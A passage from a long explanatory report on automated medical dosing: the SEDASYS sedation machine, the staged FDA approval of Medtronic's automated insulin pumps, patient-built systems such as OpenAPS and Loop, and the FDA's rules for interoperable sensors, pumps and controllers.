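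Some anaesthesiologists attributed the failure of SEDASYS more to the sedation itself. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, gave three reasons: the machine could only lower the dose, its dosing was too slow for busy endoscopy units, and moderate sedation satisfied neither patients nor doctors. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, had warned before the launch that endoscopy often requires deep sedation and that the machine might even raise costs.

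Ordinary propofol sedation went far deeper than SEDASYS's limit. *High Incidence of Burst Suppression during Propofol Sedation for Outpatient Colonoscopy* reports brain activity recordings from 119 patients who received propofol in the usual way, 118 of whom reached a depth consistent with general anaesthesia. The remaining patient had received propofol mainly by steady infusion, much as SEDASYS gave it, which hints that a different technique can achieve lighter sedation. Doctors accustomed to motionless patients might well have found SEDASYS disappointing. The satisfaction scores in the 2007 trial and Virginia Mason's thousands of cases suggest that moderate sedation was acceptable, but the trial compared SEDASYS with midazolam, and doctors used to an anaesthetist's propofol might have scored SEDASYS lower.

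Opposition from anaesthesiologists probably hurt SEDASYS most before its launch. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) attributed the slow uptake partly to their society's campaign, which ended once the FDA confined the machine to routine procedures. By 2016 Apfelbaum, a former president of the society, said the withdrawal disappointed him. The payment system seems the most important cause of the slow uptake, since it gave hospitals a reason to refuse even a machine they liked. The safety conditions came next, because they reduced both the market and the savings. Ethicon never published its sales figures, so this ranking is based on outsiders' accounts.

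### Sedation after SEDASYS

After the withdrawal, doctors at one hospital that had used SEDASYS adapted its dosing protocol so that nurses could give continuous propofol infusions by hand. *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* (Lin, La Selva et al., 2021) compared 3,331 patients sedated this way with earlier patients at the same centre.

| Method | Patients | Recovery time (minutes) | Needed brief ventilation by mask |
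|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol by hand | 3,331 | 24.8 | 4 |
| SEDASYS | 3,603 | 31.7 | 8 |
| Midazolam and fentanyl | 3,809 | 52.4 | 3 |

The differences in mask ventilation are small enough to be due to chance. The comparison suggests that much of SEDASYS's advantage over midazolam came from propofol itself and from giving it slowly and steadily, which trained nurses could also do. It does not show that automation was useless, because the groups came from different years and the nurses may have learned much from working with the machine.

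Anaesthesia was already partly automated in more ambitious ways when Mahmoud and Mason reviewed the field in 2018. In many countries, though not the United States, anaesthetists routinely used target-controlled infusion, in which a pump calculates the flow needed to reach a drug concentration that the anaesthetist has chosen. Most of these pumps use a mathematical model of the body and receive no feedback from the patient. Researchers had also built closed-loop controllers for unconsciousness, muscle relaxation, pain relief, blood pressure and fluids, generally one variable at a time. A controller that holds a patient at a target needs the authority to raise the dose as well as lower it, and SEDASYS could not raise it. In the United States, the maker of such a controller would now have to satisfy reviewers working from the FDA's 2023 guidance. Mahmoud and Mason thought that future sedation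 machines might aim for deep sedation, but that clinicians would still have to watch the patient's breathing, circulation and alertness throughout.

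## The MiniMed 670G and the staged automation of insulin

SEDASYS could lower a patient's dose by itself but could not raise it. Automated insulin pumps began with the same restriction, and the FDA lifted it in stages. In 2013 it approved Medtronic's MiniMed 530G, whose only automatic action was to stop insulin when glucose was low. The MiniMed 670G followed in 2016 and could raise background insulin as well as lower it. The 780G, approved in 2023, could also give extra doses to bring down high glucose.

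### Too much insulin and too little

Insulin moves glucose from the blood into the body's tissues. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system damages the pancreatic cells that make insulin, so people with the disease have to take it by injection or pump for life. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review, gives their number as about 9.5 million worldwide.

A healthy pancreas releases a little insulin all the time and much more after a meal. People with type 1 diabetes imitate this with background, or basal, insulin and a larger single dose, or bolus, when they eat. They calculate the mealtime dose from the carbohydrate in the food, and may add a correction dose if their glucose is already high. An insulin pump delivers all three using one rapid-acting insulin, which flows through a thin tube under the skin.

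An insulin overdose can kill within hours. Glucose falls until the brain runs short of fuel, and the person may become confused, have a seizure or lose consciousness. Insulin cannot be removed once it is delivered, and someone who is asleep may not notice the early symptoms. Too little insulin usually does harm more slowly. Glucose rises, and the body starts to burn fat, which produces acids called ketones. Over time this leads to diabetic ketoacidosis, which can also be fatal but generally gives the person more time to react. Glucose that stays moderately high for years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

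American clinicians measure glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and usually want it between 70 and 180, which is 3.9 to 10 in millimoles per litre (mmol/L), the unit common in Europe. "Time in range" is the share of the day a person's glucose is between those limits.

### From stopping insulin to adding it

The 530G read a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin that reports glucose every few minutes, and stopped insulin when glucose fell to a set threshold. Innolitics' *MINIMED 530G INSULIN PUMP*, a copy of an FDA record, classes it as a system that temporarily suspends or reduces insulin. If the user did not respond to the alarm, the pump could stop insulin for up to two hours. The FDA accepted that this was unlikely to cause serious ketoacidosis, even if the sensor was wrong and glucose was actually normal or high.

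A controller that can add insulin can make a more dangerous error than one that can only withhold it. If the sensor reads too high, the controller may give insulin to someone whose glucose is already falling. The 670G was the first system the FDA approved to add insulin automatically, though it could adjust only background insulin.

| System | FDA approval | What the pump does by itself | What the user still does |
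|---|---|---|---|
| 530G | 2013 | Suspends insulin when glucose is low | Sets background rates; gives meal and correction doses |
| 670G | 2016 | Raises, lowers or stops background insulin | Gives meal doses; decides on correction doses |
| 780G | 2023 | Also gives correction doses | Announces meals |

Medtronic's 670G and 780G are hybrid closed loops because the user still has to enter meals into the pump. Food can raise glucose faster than insulin under the skin can act, so a controller that responds only after the sensor shows a rise acts too late. A 670G user who forgot the mealtime dose could expect very high glucose afterwards. Some patients also built their own automated systems, and the FDA later authorised controllers separately from pumps.

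### One cycle of the 670G

Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System*, a copy of the FDA's safety summary, describes the cycle that the pump repeats every five minutes in Auto Mode. The sensor produces a small current proportional to the glucose in the fluid between the cells. A transmitter filters the signal and sends it to the pump by radio. The pump converts the signal into a glucose value, which it calibrates against the user's recent fingerstick blood tests, and the controller then sets the background insulin. The controller's standard target is 120 mg/dL, which the user can raise to 150 mg/dL for exercise.

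The controller is of a type that engineers call proportional-integral-derivative, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. Medtronic's algorithm is proprietary, but the textbook form is

insulin rate = P × e + I × (sum of past e) + D × (change in e)

where e is the gap between the reading and the target, and P, I and D set how strongly the controller reacts to each part. Suppose the reading is 180 and was 195 five minutes earlier. The gap is 60, so the first term calls for more insulin. The change in the gap is −15, so the third term calls for less, because glucose is already coming down. The middle term corrects for a gap that has lasted a long time. Insulin keeps working for hours after it enters the body, so the third term is needed to prevent overshoot.

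The 670G let the user decide whether to take a correction dose for high glucose. If a fingerstick result was above 150 mg/dL, the pump calculated whether a correction was needed and, if so, recommended one.

The label required users to confirm sensor readings with a fingerstick before adjusting treatment, even though the controller used the sensor to adjust background insulin every five minutes. The two decisions carry different risks, because a mealtime dose delivers a lot of insulin at once, while the controller makes small changes that it can reverse at the next reading. In a study of 89 people, the sensor's readings differed from the reference value by an average of 9.6 per cent.

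The fingersticks also guarded against falsely high sensor readings, which the pump could not easily detect alone. Such a reading can mislead the controller and stop the low-glucose alarm from sounding, since both depend on the same sensor. A fingerstick measures glucose independently of that sensor. The 670G needed at least two a day for calibration, and Medtronic recommended four.

### What sent users back to manual mode

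A new user had to run the pump manually for 48 hours before Auto Mode would start. The user also had to enter a recent fingerstick result and settings agreed with a clinician.

While in Auto Mode, the pump switched to a fallback called Safe Basal if sensor readings stopped arriving for more than five minutes, if the sensor seemed faulty or its readings didn't match a fingerstick test, or if the controller had been giving too much or too little background insulin. Safe Basal delivered insulin at a steady rate while the pump prompted the user to fix the problem. If the problem lasted 90 minutes, the pump left Auto Mode and returned to its preprogrammed background rates.

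A steady rate avoids the ketoacidosis that stopping insulin completely would eventually cause, but someone still has to notice the prompt and act on it. That was also a reason the label advised against the pump for people who could not see or hear its alarms.

### Testing controllers on simulated patients

Before a controller adjusts insulin in people, its developers need evidence that it won't cause dangerously low blood sugar. That evidence traditionally came from animal tests. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a computer simulator, built at the universities of Virginia and Padova, that the FDA accepted in January 2008 as a substitute for those tests.

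The simulator contains 300 virtual patients, with equal numbers of adults, adolescents and children. Each is a set of equations for how food passes through the stomach and gut, how the liver releases glucose and how insulin makes the tissues take up glucose. The equations have 26 parameters, whose values differ from patient to patient. The simulator also models errors and delays in the sensor readings, and the delay between the pump's delivery of insulin and its arrival in the blood. A researcher chooses the meals, connects a controller and sees how often glucose goes too high or too low.

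In April 2008 the FDA let the Virginia team begin a closed-loop trial in people solely on the basis of simulations. UVA Health, the university's health system, said this cut development from several years to six months. Other groups soon used the simulator too. Cobelli, who helped create it, reported in *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2022) that researchers in a consortium had submitted 140 versions of their algorithms, from about 16 projects, to a centre that ran the virtual trials.

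Three hundred varied simulated patients can expose problems that a handful of dogs would miss. But the first version of the simulator underestimated hypoglycemia, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. In real people, insulin has a stronger effect once glucose falls below a certain level, and the 2008 equations left this out. A controller could therefore look safer in the simulator than it would be in a person. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, added the effect to a version they submitted to the FDA in 2013.

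The virtual patients were also based on less data about diabetes than one might expect from their number. Dalla Man and colleagues explain that in 2008 there were reliable figures on how the parameters vary between people only for adults without diabetes. The developers kept that pattern of variation and shifted some of the averages to represent type 1 diabetes, then shifted them again for children and adolescents. The early versions also did not account for changes in insulin sensitivity during the day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. A 2017 version corrected this.

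Kovatchev and colleagues had called simulation "a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". The FDA's decision was consistent with that, because it accepted simulation in place of animal testing but not human trials. Medtronic still relied at least in part on animal testing for the 670G, trying an early version of the algorithm on dogs before people.

### The trial behind the approval

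Medtronic tested the 670G on 126 people aged 14 to 75 at ten centres between June 2015 and March 2016, and 123 completed the study. Participants first wore the pump for two weeks with its automated features off, as a baseline. They then used it at home for three months and could switch on Auto Mode after the first six days.

All but one of them also spent six days in a hotel, where they exercised for at least four hours a day and ate what they liked while staff took frequent blood samples. This was a sensible way to test the controller, because exercise and unpredictable meals are two of the hardest things for it to handle.

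The study had no control group, and Medtronic compared each phase with the baseline. The FDA called the study descriptive and said it did not test a hypothesis or try to compare the pump with other treatments.

| Measure | Baseline, automation off | Three-month study |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensor glucose (mg/dL) | 150.2 | 150.8 |
| Time in range (70–180) | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Time at or below 70 | 5.9% | 3.3% |
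| Time at or below 50 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Time above 180 | 27.4% | 24.5% |

Participants spent about 79 more minutes a day with their glucose in the target range and about 37 fewer minutes a day with it too low. Their average glucose hardly changed because the controller reduced both highs and lows.

HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly three months, fell from 7.4 to 6.9 per cent. It is doubtful that the automation deserves most of the credit. Doctors commonly convert between the two measures with the formula

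HbA1c = (average glucose + 46.7) / 28.7

and the baseline average of 150.2 gives 6.9 per cent. The participants had apparently reached that level during the two weeks before anyone switched on Auto Mode. Training, a new sensor and the attention that comes with being in a trial may explain much of the improvement. The reduction in lows is better evidence for the controller, because it appeared between the two phases, although people may also have become more skilled with the pump over three months.

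No participant had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis. The FDA announced that there had been no serious adverse events, though its safety summary lists four that were unrelated to the pump, including a case of appendicitis.

The summary also lists 24 episodes of severe high glucose, seven during the baseline and 17 during the study. Most of the equipment-related episodes came from problems where the tube enters the skin. Five came from a software fault that drained the pump's backup battery. Medtronic fixed the fault before approval, so the pump that went on sale differed slightly from the one those participants had worn. In one case, the steady rate in Safe Basal was too low to keep glucose under control. Medtronic changed nothing, reasoning that the fallback had worked as designed.

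### What zero events among 123 people can show

A trial with no severe events does not show that the risk is zero. Suppose each user has a probability p of a severe low over the trial, and that one person's result does not affect another's. The chance that all 123 escape is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 123 times. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

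(1 − p)^123 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/123) ≈ 0.024

For a trial of n people with no events, 3/n gives nearly the same answer, and 3/123 is 2.4 per cent. The trial could not rule out a severe low in about one user in 41 over three months. If the risk stayed constant, that would be roughly 9 per cent a year, or 9,000 of every 100,000 users. Ruling out a three-month risk above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 people with no events.

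The true risk was probably well below the upper limit, at least for people like the participants. But Medtronic had chosen people who were unlikely to come to harm. It excluded anyone with two or more severe lows in the previous six months, or with recent ketoacidosis. Everyone had used a pump for more than six months, and a companion had to sleep under the same roof every night. For the first two weeks of Auto Mode, participants uploaded their data daily so that Medtronic could monitor them. The 3/n rule accounts only for chance, not for differences between the participants and users who live alone or have never worn a pump.

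Without a control group, nobody could tell how many severe lows the same people would have had with their old pumps, and the number might also have been zero. In its approval order, the FDA (2016) required a year-long controlled study after approval to address this. A year-long comparison can measure the benefit more fairly and include illnesses, holidays and lapses in attention, but only an enormous study could find a fault that affects one pump in 10,000. The agency depends on injury reports to find rare faults, including those behind the later recalls of insulin pumps. It also required Medtronic to report each year how many devices it had sold, so that reviewers could calculate an injury rate.

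This was thin evidence for giving a device a new kind of authority, but the alternative was also unsafe, because people with type 1 diabetes were already giving themselves a dangerous drug several times a day, often with no one watching while they slept. The FDA approved the device 104 days after submission, according to Medtronic (2017), and did not convene an advisory panel.

### Limits on age and dose

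The 670G was originally intended for people aged 14 and over. A boxed warning said it should not be used by anyone under seven, or by anyone who needed less than eight units of insulin a day, because the system required at least that much to operate safely. Medtronic had to print the warning in its advertisements as well as in the manual.

The FDA widened the age range as trials in children finished, extending approval to ages 7 to 13 in June 2018. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) states that the device had not physically changed. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* reports that none of the 105 children in the supporting trial had a severe low in more than 13,000 days of use, including the baseline period. By the same 3/n calculation, the upper limit on the risk of a severe low was 2.9 per cent per child over the trial. The FDA again required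 a study after approval.

In August 2020 the FDA approved the MiniMed 770G for children as young as two. The hardware was newer, but the algorithm was essentially that of the 670G, which four years earlier had carried a warning against use in children under seven. Innolitics' *MiniMed 770G System* shows that the FDA had given the 770G priority as a breakthrough device because children aged two to six had no approved or cleared alternative.

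Some limits stayed the same or became stricter. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) for the 780G sets the minimum age at seven, keeps the minimum of eight units of insulin a day and adds a maximum of 250. Although the newer algorithm can do more by itself, its approval did not extend to the younger children covered by the older algorithm's approval.

### Why many users stopped

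Many people stopped using Auto Mode in everyday life. According to Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020), 30 per cent of the young people in one study stopped within six months. Berget, a nurse who led that research, later reported that 49 per cent had stopped within a year. Both figures came from a single specialist centre. In a Boston Children's Hospital study of first-time users, nearly a fifth stopped, according to the Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019).

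Adults kept using automatic control for longer. In a study of 276 users described by the limbic, a medical news site, people aged 26 to 49 kept it on for 79 per cent of the time and those over 60 for 85 per cent, with little change over a year. Users under 26 began at 71 per cent, and their use declined. But *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1* cites a demographically diverse group of adults in which 31 per cent never turned the feature on. The participants in Medtronic's trial, by contrast, had all volunteered to use it, and 96 per cent of them were white.

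Users complained most often about the work of calibrating the sensor, answering alarms, counting carbohydrates and dealing with exits from Auto Mode. In the children's trial, the pump left Auto Mode an average of 5.8 times a week, and prolonged high glucose was a leading cause. People also stopped because of problems with insurance and supplies, irritation from wearing the devices, and smaller improvements in glucose than they had hoped for. Those who began with high HbA1c tended to use automatic control less, although they had the most to gain from it.

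Exits cannot account for all of this. In Berget's study, young people wore the sensor 78 per cent of the time in the first month but only 55 per cent in the twelfth, so some were giving up the equipment as well as the algorithm. Their time in range fell from 61 to 54 per cent over the same period. Berget found that using automatic control at least 69 per cent of the time was associated with reaching the HbA1c goal, but people who keep a demanding device running may also be more careful about their diabetes in other ways.

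The exits from automated mode were meant to protect users. Bailey, a clinician quoted in The Hospitalist, said regulators first regarded them as a safety feature because they thought of standard care as safe. But an exit protects the user only if manual control is safer at that moment. It probably is when the sensor has failed, because the controller would be dosing from bad data. The case for an exit is weaker when glucose stays high for a long time. The user needs to know, since the cause may be a blocked tube or a forgotten mealtime dose, but an alarm can alert them without switching off the automation. In the 670G trial, people spent almost twice as much time with low glucose at baseline, without automation, as they did during the three-month study. This comparison somewhat overstates the danger of an exit, because the baseline also excluded the feature that suspends insulin before a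 low.

### More authority and less work

Medtronic withdrew the 670G from sale in 2021. Its eventual successor, the 780G, gives correction doses without user confirmation and no longer requires fingersticks to calibrate the sensor. It keeps Safe Basal and the 90-minute limit. Bailey said regulators had come to see hybrid closed loops as generally safer than manual treatment and had allowed newer designs to have fewer rules that force users out of automatic control.

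The FDA approved the 780G on 21 April 2023 (FDA, *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, 2023), about three years after European approval. Healio's *FDA approves next-generation advanced hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery system* reports that users in an American trial spent 75 per cent of their time in range and 1.8 per cent below it. A European trial included a control group, which the 670G trial had lacked, and randomly assigned 82 people to the 780G or to daily injections with a glucose sensor. After six months, time in range had risen by 27.6 percentage points more in the 780G group. Because the trial compared the whole package of pump, sensor and algorithm with injections, it cannot isolate the effect of automatic corrections.

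A trial called FLAIR compared the 670G directly with the newer algorithm in adolescents and young adults, the group most likely to stop using the system. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the newer algorithm led to more time in range, similar time spent low, and fewer alerts. Letting the controller add more insulin by itself therefore did not increase lows in that trial, though severe lows are rare enough that a difference in them could easily have gone undetected.

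## Interchangeable parts and patient-built insulin systems

Medtronic made the 670G's sensor, controller and pump, and the FDA approved them as a single system. Before the 670G went on sale, some patients and parents were already connecting sensors and pumps with software they had written themselves. The FDA warned against these home-built systems but also wrote rules that let companies sell the three parts separately. One controller that began as a patients' project reached the market under those rules.

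### OpenAPS and Loop

Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote an algorithm that could link an older insulin pump to a glucose sensor. According to The Hospitalist, they published the code and all related materials in 2015 under the name OpenAPS so that anyone could build the same system. The older pumps were useful because a security weakness let other devices send them commands. Other people used Loop, an iPhone app, or AndroidAPS, an Android app that can use the OpenAPS algorithm.

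Many of these users belonged to a movement that began in 2013 under the slogan #WeAreNotWaiting. AndroidAPS's *Introduction to APS and AAPS* attributes the movement to the slow pace of commercial development. The FDA later acknowledged two other motives, cost and personal preference.

The design that OpenAPS published relies on arithmetic that pump users already know. Every five minutes, the software predicts where glucose will end up:

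eventual glucose = current glucose − (sensitivity × active insulin)

Sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers the person's glucose, and active insulin is what the body has received but not yet used. With a reading of 180 mg/dL, a sensitivity of 50 and one active unit, the predicted glucose is 130 mg/dL. If the prediction is too high or too low, the software sets a temporary background rate on the pump, typically for 30 minutes. If the software then crashes or loses contact with the pump, the temporary rate expires and the pump returns to its normal schedule.

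The original algorithm could not give a bolus, only change the background rate. Pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often they will give one, so a bug that repeated the same command could deliver a lethal amount. Repeating a command for a temporary rate only makes that rate last slightly longer. The software also kept the rate below the lowest of three limits:

- the maximum set on the pump;
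- three times the highest background rate in the person's daily schedule;
- four times the rate scheduled for that moment.

Suppose those limits come to 4, 3 and 3.2 units an hour, and the scheduled rate is 0.8. The software can then set a rate of at most 3 units an hour. Over half an hour that delivers 1.1 units more than scheduled, enough to lower this person's glucose by about 55 mg/dL. The designers wanted any excess to be small enough for the user to correct by eating sugar. That works only if the user is awake or an alarm wakes them, because several hours at the maximum rate would lower glucose much further.

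By default, the software could withhold insulin and later make up for what it had withheld, but it could not add insulin to bring down high glucose until the user raised a setting. A new user's system therefore started with roughly the authority that the FDA had given the 530G.

A later version of OpenAPS gave very small boluses around meals. Before each one, it checked the pump's history and insulin reservoir, and whether another bolus was under way. It also set the background insulin rate to zero for long enough to bring glucose back into range if the meal stopped raising it. Each dose was at most a third of the insulin the software calculated was needed, so two controllers acting at the same moment would deliver no more than two-thirds of that amount.

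### What studies of home-built systems found

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who started using Loop. The youngest was one year old, so some parents were taking this risk for a child. Average time in range rose from 67 to 73 per cent over six months. The study had no control group, and the participants were already doing well, with an average HbA1c of 6.8 per cent.

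*A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* describes a British comparison of 30 people on home-built systems with 38 on the 670G. After six months, the home-built group spent 78.5 per cent of the time in range and the 670G group 68.2 per cent. The comparison was not randomised, and people willing to build their own systems may already manage their diabetes more closely.

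*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports CREATE, a randomised trial that assigned 44 people to an open-source automated system and 53 to a pump and sensor with no automation between them. About half were children aged 7 to 15, and the rest were aged 16 to 70. The automated system combined the OpenAPS algorithm, running on an Android phone, with a Dexcom sensor and a pump that was not yet in commercial production.

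| Result | Open-source system | Pump and sensor without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range at the start | 61.2% | 57.7% |
| Time in range in the last two weeks of the 24-week trial | 71.2% | 54.5% |
| Severe low glucose or ketoacidosis | None | None |

After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day. The open-source system helped adults and children about equally. Two people using it withdrew because of connection problems. None of its 44 users had a severe event, but with so few users the risk over the trial could still have been as high as about 7 per cent, by the 3/n rule.

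Many participants had little or no experience of automated insulin delivery. Lewis, one of the investigators, said in the American Diabetes Association's *New Study Shows Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery is a Safe and Effective* (2022) that participants who started with the lowest time in range improved most. This is good evidence that the algorithm works for ordinary patients. But the researchers chose the pump, sensor and software version, so the trial did not test whether ordinary patients could assemble a safe system themselves.

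### The overdose behind the FDA's warning

In May 2019 the FDA warned patients not to use unauthorised diabetes devices, after a report that one user had received an insulin overdose. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) reports that the patient had an FDA-authorised sensor, but an unauthorised device used its own algorithm to convert the sensor's signal into glucose values. It sent these to an unauthorised dosing system, which responded to repeated false high readings by giving too much insulin. The patient needed medical treatment but survived, according to Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019).

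The FDA could not tell whether the converted glucose values were wrong or the dosing software had misread a correct signal. The OpenAPS design protects against a bad reading mainly by recalculating when the next reading arrives, which does not help if the readings stay wrong. Dose limits would still reduce the harm.

One report is weak evidence of how often such accidents happen. Nobody had a reliable count of users, and a home-built system has no manufacturer with a legal duty to report injuries. In its announcement, the FDA also accused companies of illegally selling some of the components. It offered patients the alternative of combining devices it had reviewed for use together.

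### Separate rules for the sensor, the pump and the controller

The FDA began writing rules for such combinations before the overdose report. It created a category for each type of part when it authorised the first device of that type through the De Novo route. It published the formal orders in 2022.

| Part | First device | Authorised | What the device must do if communication fails |
|---|---|---|---|
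| Sensor | Dexcom G6 | March 2018 | Avoid gaps in its data that would stop connected devices from working as intended |
| Pump | Tandem t:slim X2 | February 2019 | Maintain safe treatment, for example by returning to a preprogrammed rate |
| Controller | Tandem Control-IQ | December 2019 | Maintain safe treatment, and handle and log critical events during the interruption |

All three categories are in class II, the FDA's middle risk class, with extra conditions called special controls. Other companies with similar parts can use the 510(k) route. Older sensors needed premarket approval, according to T1D Exchange. European law puts automated closed-loop insulin systems in its highest risk class.

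The sensor rules are the most precise. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires the maker to compare readings with laboratory blood tests in a clinical study. For readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the maker must show with 95 per cent confidence that more than 70 per cent are within 15 per cent of the true value and more than 99 per cent are within 40 per cent. In the study, the sensor may never read above 180 when blood glucose is below 70, the error most likely to cause a dangerous overdose.

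A controller's designer can use these figures to plan for the errors of any sensor in the category. But a sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, and if it barely meets the category's requirements, almost three of those could be wrong by more than 40 per cent.

FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires tests of how accurately the pump delivers insulin and how quickly it detects a blockage. The pump must also keep working safely if it receives data outside the specified limits. This requirement guards against a faulty command from another company's software.

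The controller's maker must show that the whole combination works. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data, a study of whether users can operate the device safely, and performance specifications for the sensors and pumps that connect to it. The controller may normally use only sensors and pumps from the other two categories, and its label must list the exact combinations allowed. Patients therefore have more choice than they had with the 670G, but they still cannot combine sensors and pumps freely.

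These conditions reduce but do not eliminate the risk of a bad combination. When the FDA authorised Control-IQ, it cautioned that the controller could still miscalculate a dose or lose contact with another device, according to MobiHealthNews. In February 2026, the agency also cleared Medtronic's low-glucose algorithm as a separate controller under the new category (FDA, 2026).

### Control-IQ and the iLet

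Control-IQ's main trial in 2019 compared it with a pump and sensor without closed-loop control in 168 people aged 14 and over. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with Control-IQ over six months and stayed at 59 per cent in the control group. Time with low glucose also fell. All participants completed the trial, whereas many 670G users gave up automatic control in everyday life. However, trial volunteers are usually more persistent than other patients.

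This was stronger evidence than Medtronic's uncontrolled trial of the 670G, even though Control-IQ took the less demanding regulatory route. Later trials had similar results. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, which pooled seven of them, found a gain of about 12 percentage points in time in range but no significant reduction in daytime lows.

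OpenAPS depends on users who know their own insulin settings. The iLet, a commercial system made by Beta Bionics, needs only the user's body weight to start. *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* explains that the iLet initially assumes a daily total of 0.6 units of insulin per kilogram, or 42 units for someone who weighs 70 kilograms, and then adapts to the person's glucose patterns. Users report whether each meal is their usual size, larger or smaller, instead of counting carbohydrates, and the iLet learns a dose for each size.

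Researchers tested the iLet against people's existing insulin treatment in a 13-week randomised trial published in 2022. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, which combined four sets of randomised results with 90 to 324 participants each, reports that HbA1c fell by about 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. Time in range rose, with little increase in low blood sugar. Thirteen weeks is a short time to look for rare harms, but the results suggest that automated insulin delivery can work without a user who is able to tune it.

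The iLet's simplicity also leaves users with less control, since they cannot give themselves a correction dose or change the background rate. It has no setting for insulin strength, so when patients switch to double-strength insulin, clinicians have to enter a false weight to get the right dose. The article on concentrated insulin recommends erasing what the iLet has learned and entering half the person's real weight, so that it starts with half the usual dose.

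### Tidepool Loop

Tidepool, a non-profit organisation, set out in 2018 to turn Loop into an authorised product that would work with several companies' devices. Tidepool says it submitted code reviews, simulations and thousands of tests to the FDA, and used the data from Lum's study as real-world evidence. Brandon Arbiter, one of that study's investigators, had helped start the project. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop as a class II controller in January 2023.

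Patients could not use Tidepool's controller because no available pump worked with it, as Diabettech's *Tidepool Loop* pointed out at the time. DiabetesWise reports that Medtronic and Tidepool stopped developing a compatible pump, while Insulet, another pump maker, put its resources into its own automated system. The FDA could authorise a controller for use with other companies' pumps, but did not make those companies cooperate.

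A new company, Sequel Med Tech, eventually brought the algorithm to patients in twiist, a pump system launched in July 2025. Tidepool had designed its controller as a separate phone app, but in twiist the algorithm is built into the pump, according to Close Concerns' *Sequel Med Tech and Senseonics expand US availability of twiist integration*. The system worked with only one sensor until a second became available in 2026.

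Diabettech's *A "twiist" of Fate* (2026) estimated that there were 2,000 to 5,000 users in December 2025, but called its figures speculative. It argued that Loop suits people who want to adjust their own settings, and that Sequel needed something simpler to reach a larger market. In January 2026, Sequel agreed to add a second controller, from the French company Diabeloop (2026). This controller starts from body weight and total daily insulin and can work without meal announcements. The companies planned to launch it in the United States in 2027. Bellini (2026) reported in *Diabetes Dialogue* in October that the FDA had also cleared twiist for type 2 diabetes.

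Sequel's website advertises a 90 per cent reduction in severe lows with Loop. twiist's *Loop Algorithm* notes that the result came from the original Loop on a different device, before Tidepool added further safeguards. Those safeguards may make the product safer, but the figure does not measure the product's own performance.

### Were regulators too slow, or users reckless?

Hobbyists made OpenAPS public a year before the FDA approved the 670G, and CREATE later showed that the OpenAPS algorithm worked. The FDA's reviews account for little of the wait for commercial systems. The agency took 104 days to approve the 670G and between 108 and 151 days to authorise the first device in each component category. Some reviews took longer, and Innolitics lists one of 400 days for a version of Insulet's controller. Companies spent most of the wait on development and testing, some of it to produce evidence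 the FDA would ask for. Tidepool Loop had no pump for two and a half years after clearance, for commercial reasons.

CREATE is evidence against the view that only a skilled few could use the home-built systems' algorithm safely, since many participants were new to automation. Building and maintaining a system is a different task from using one. The people in Lum's study had already achieved good control, and the overdose that the FDA reported involved an untested connection between devices. The hobbyists were right that their algorithm was good enough for wider use, but the FDA was also right to worry about how people connected it to other devices. The component rules address that worry, though they came too late for the first builders.

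### Who answers for a fault

People who use the OpenAPS documentation agree to release its contributors from liability and accept full responsibility for what happens. For an authorised combination of devices, the controller's maker must have a plan that divides injury reporting, complaints and investigations among the companies whose devices connect to it. Without such a plan, each company could assume that another was dealing with the problem.

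The FDA also requires the pump and the controller to keep records so that investigators can trace dosing errors. If the controller orders one unit and the pump delivers two, the logs would differ, and the pump would probably be at fault. A sensor error is harder to find. If a person's glucose is 110 but the sensor reports 200, the controller may calculate the dose correctly from the wrong reading, and the pump may deliver exactly that dose. The logs would then match, and investigators would need a blood test from around that time to discover the error.

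Every part might even have met its specification, because the sensor rules tolerate a few large errors. In that case the controller's maker seems the most reasonable party to hold responsible, since it chose which sensors to accept and had to show that its algorithm was safe with them. The FDA's rules assign the work of reporting and investigating, but leave contracts and the courts to decide who owes compensation.

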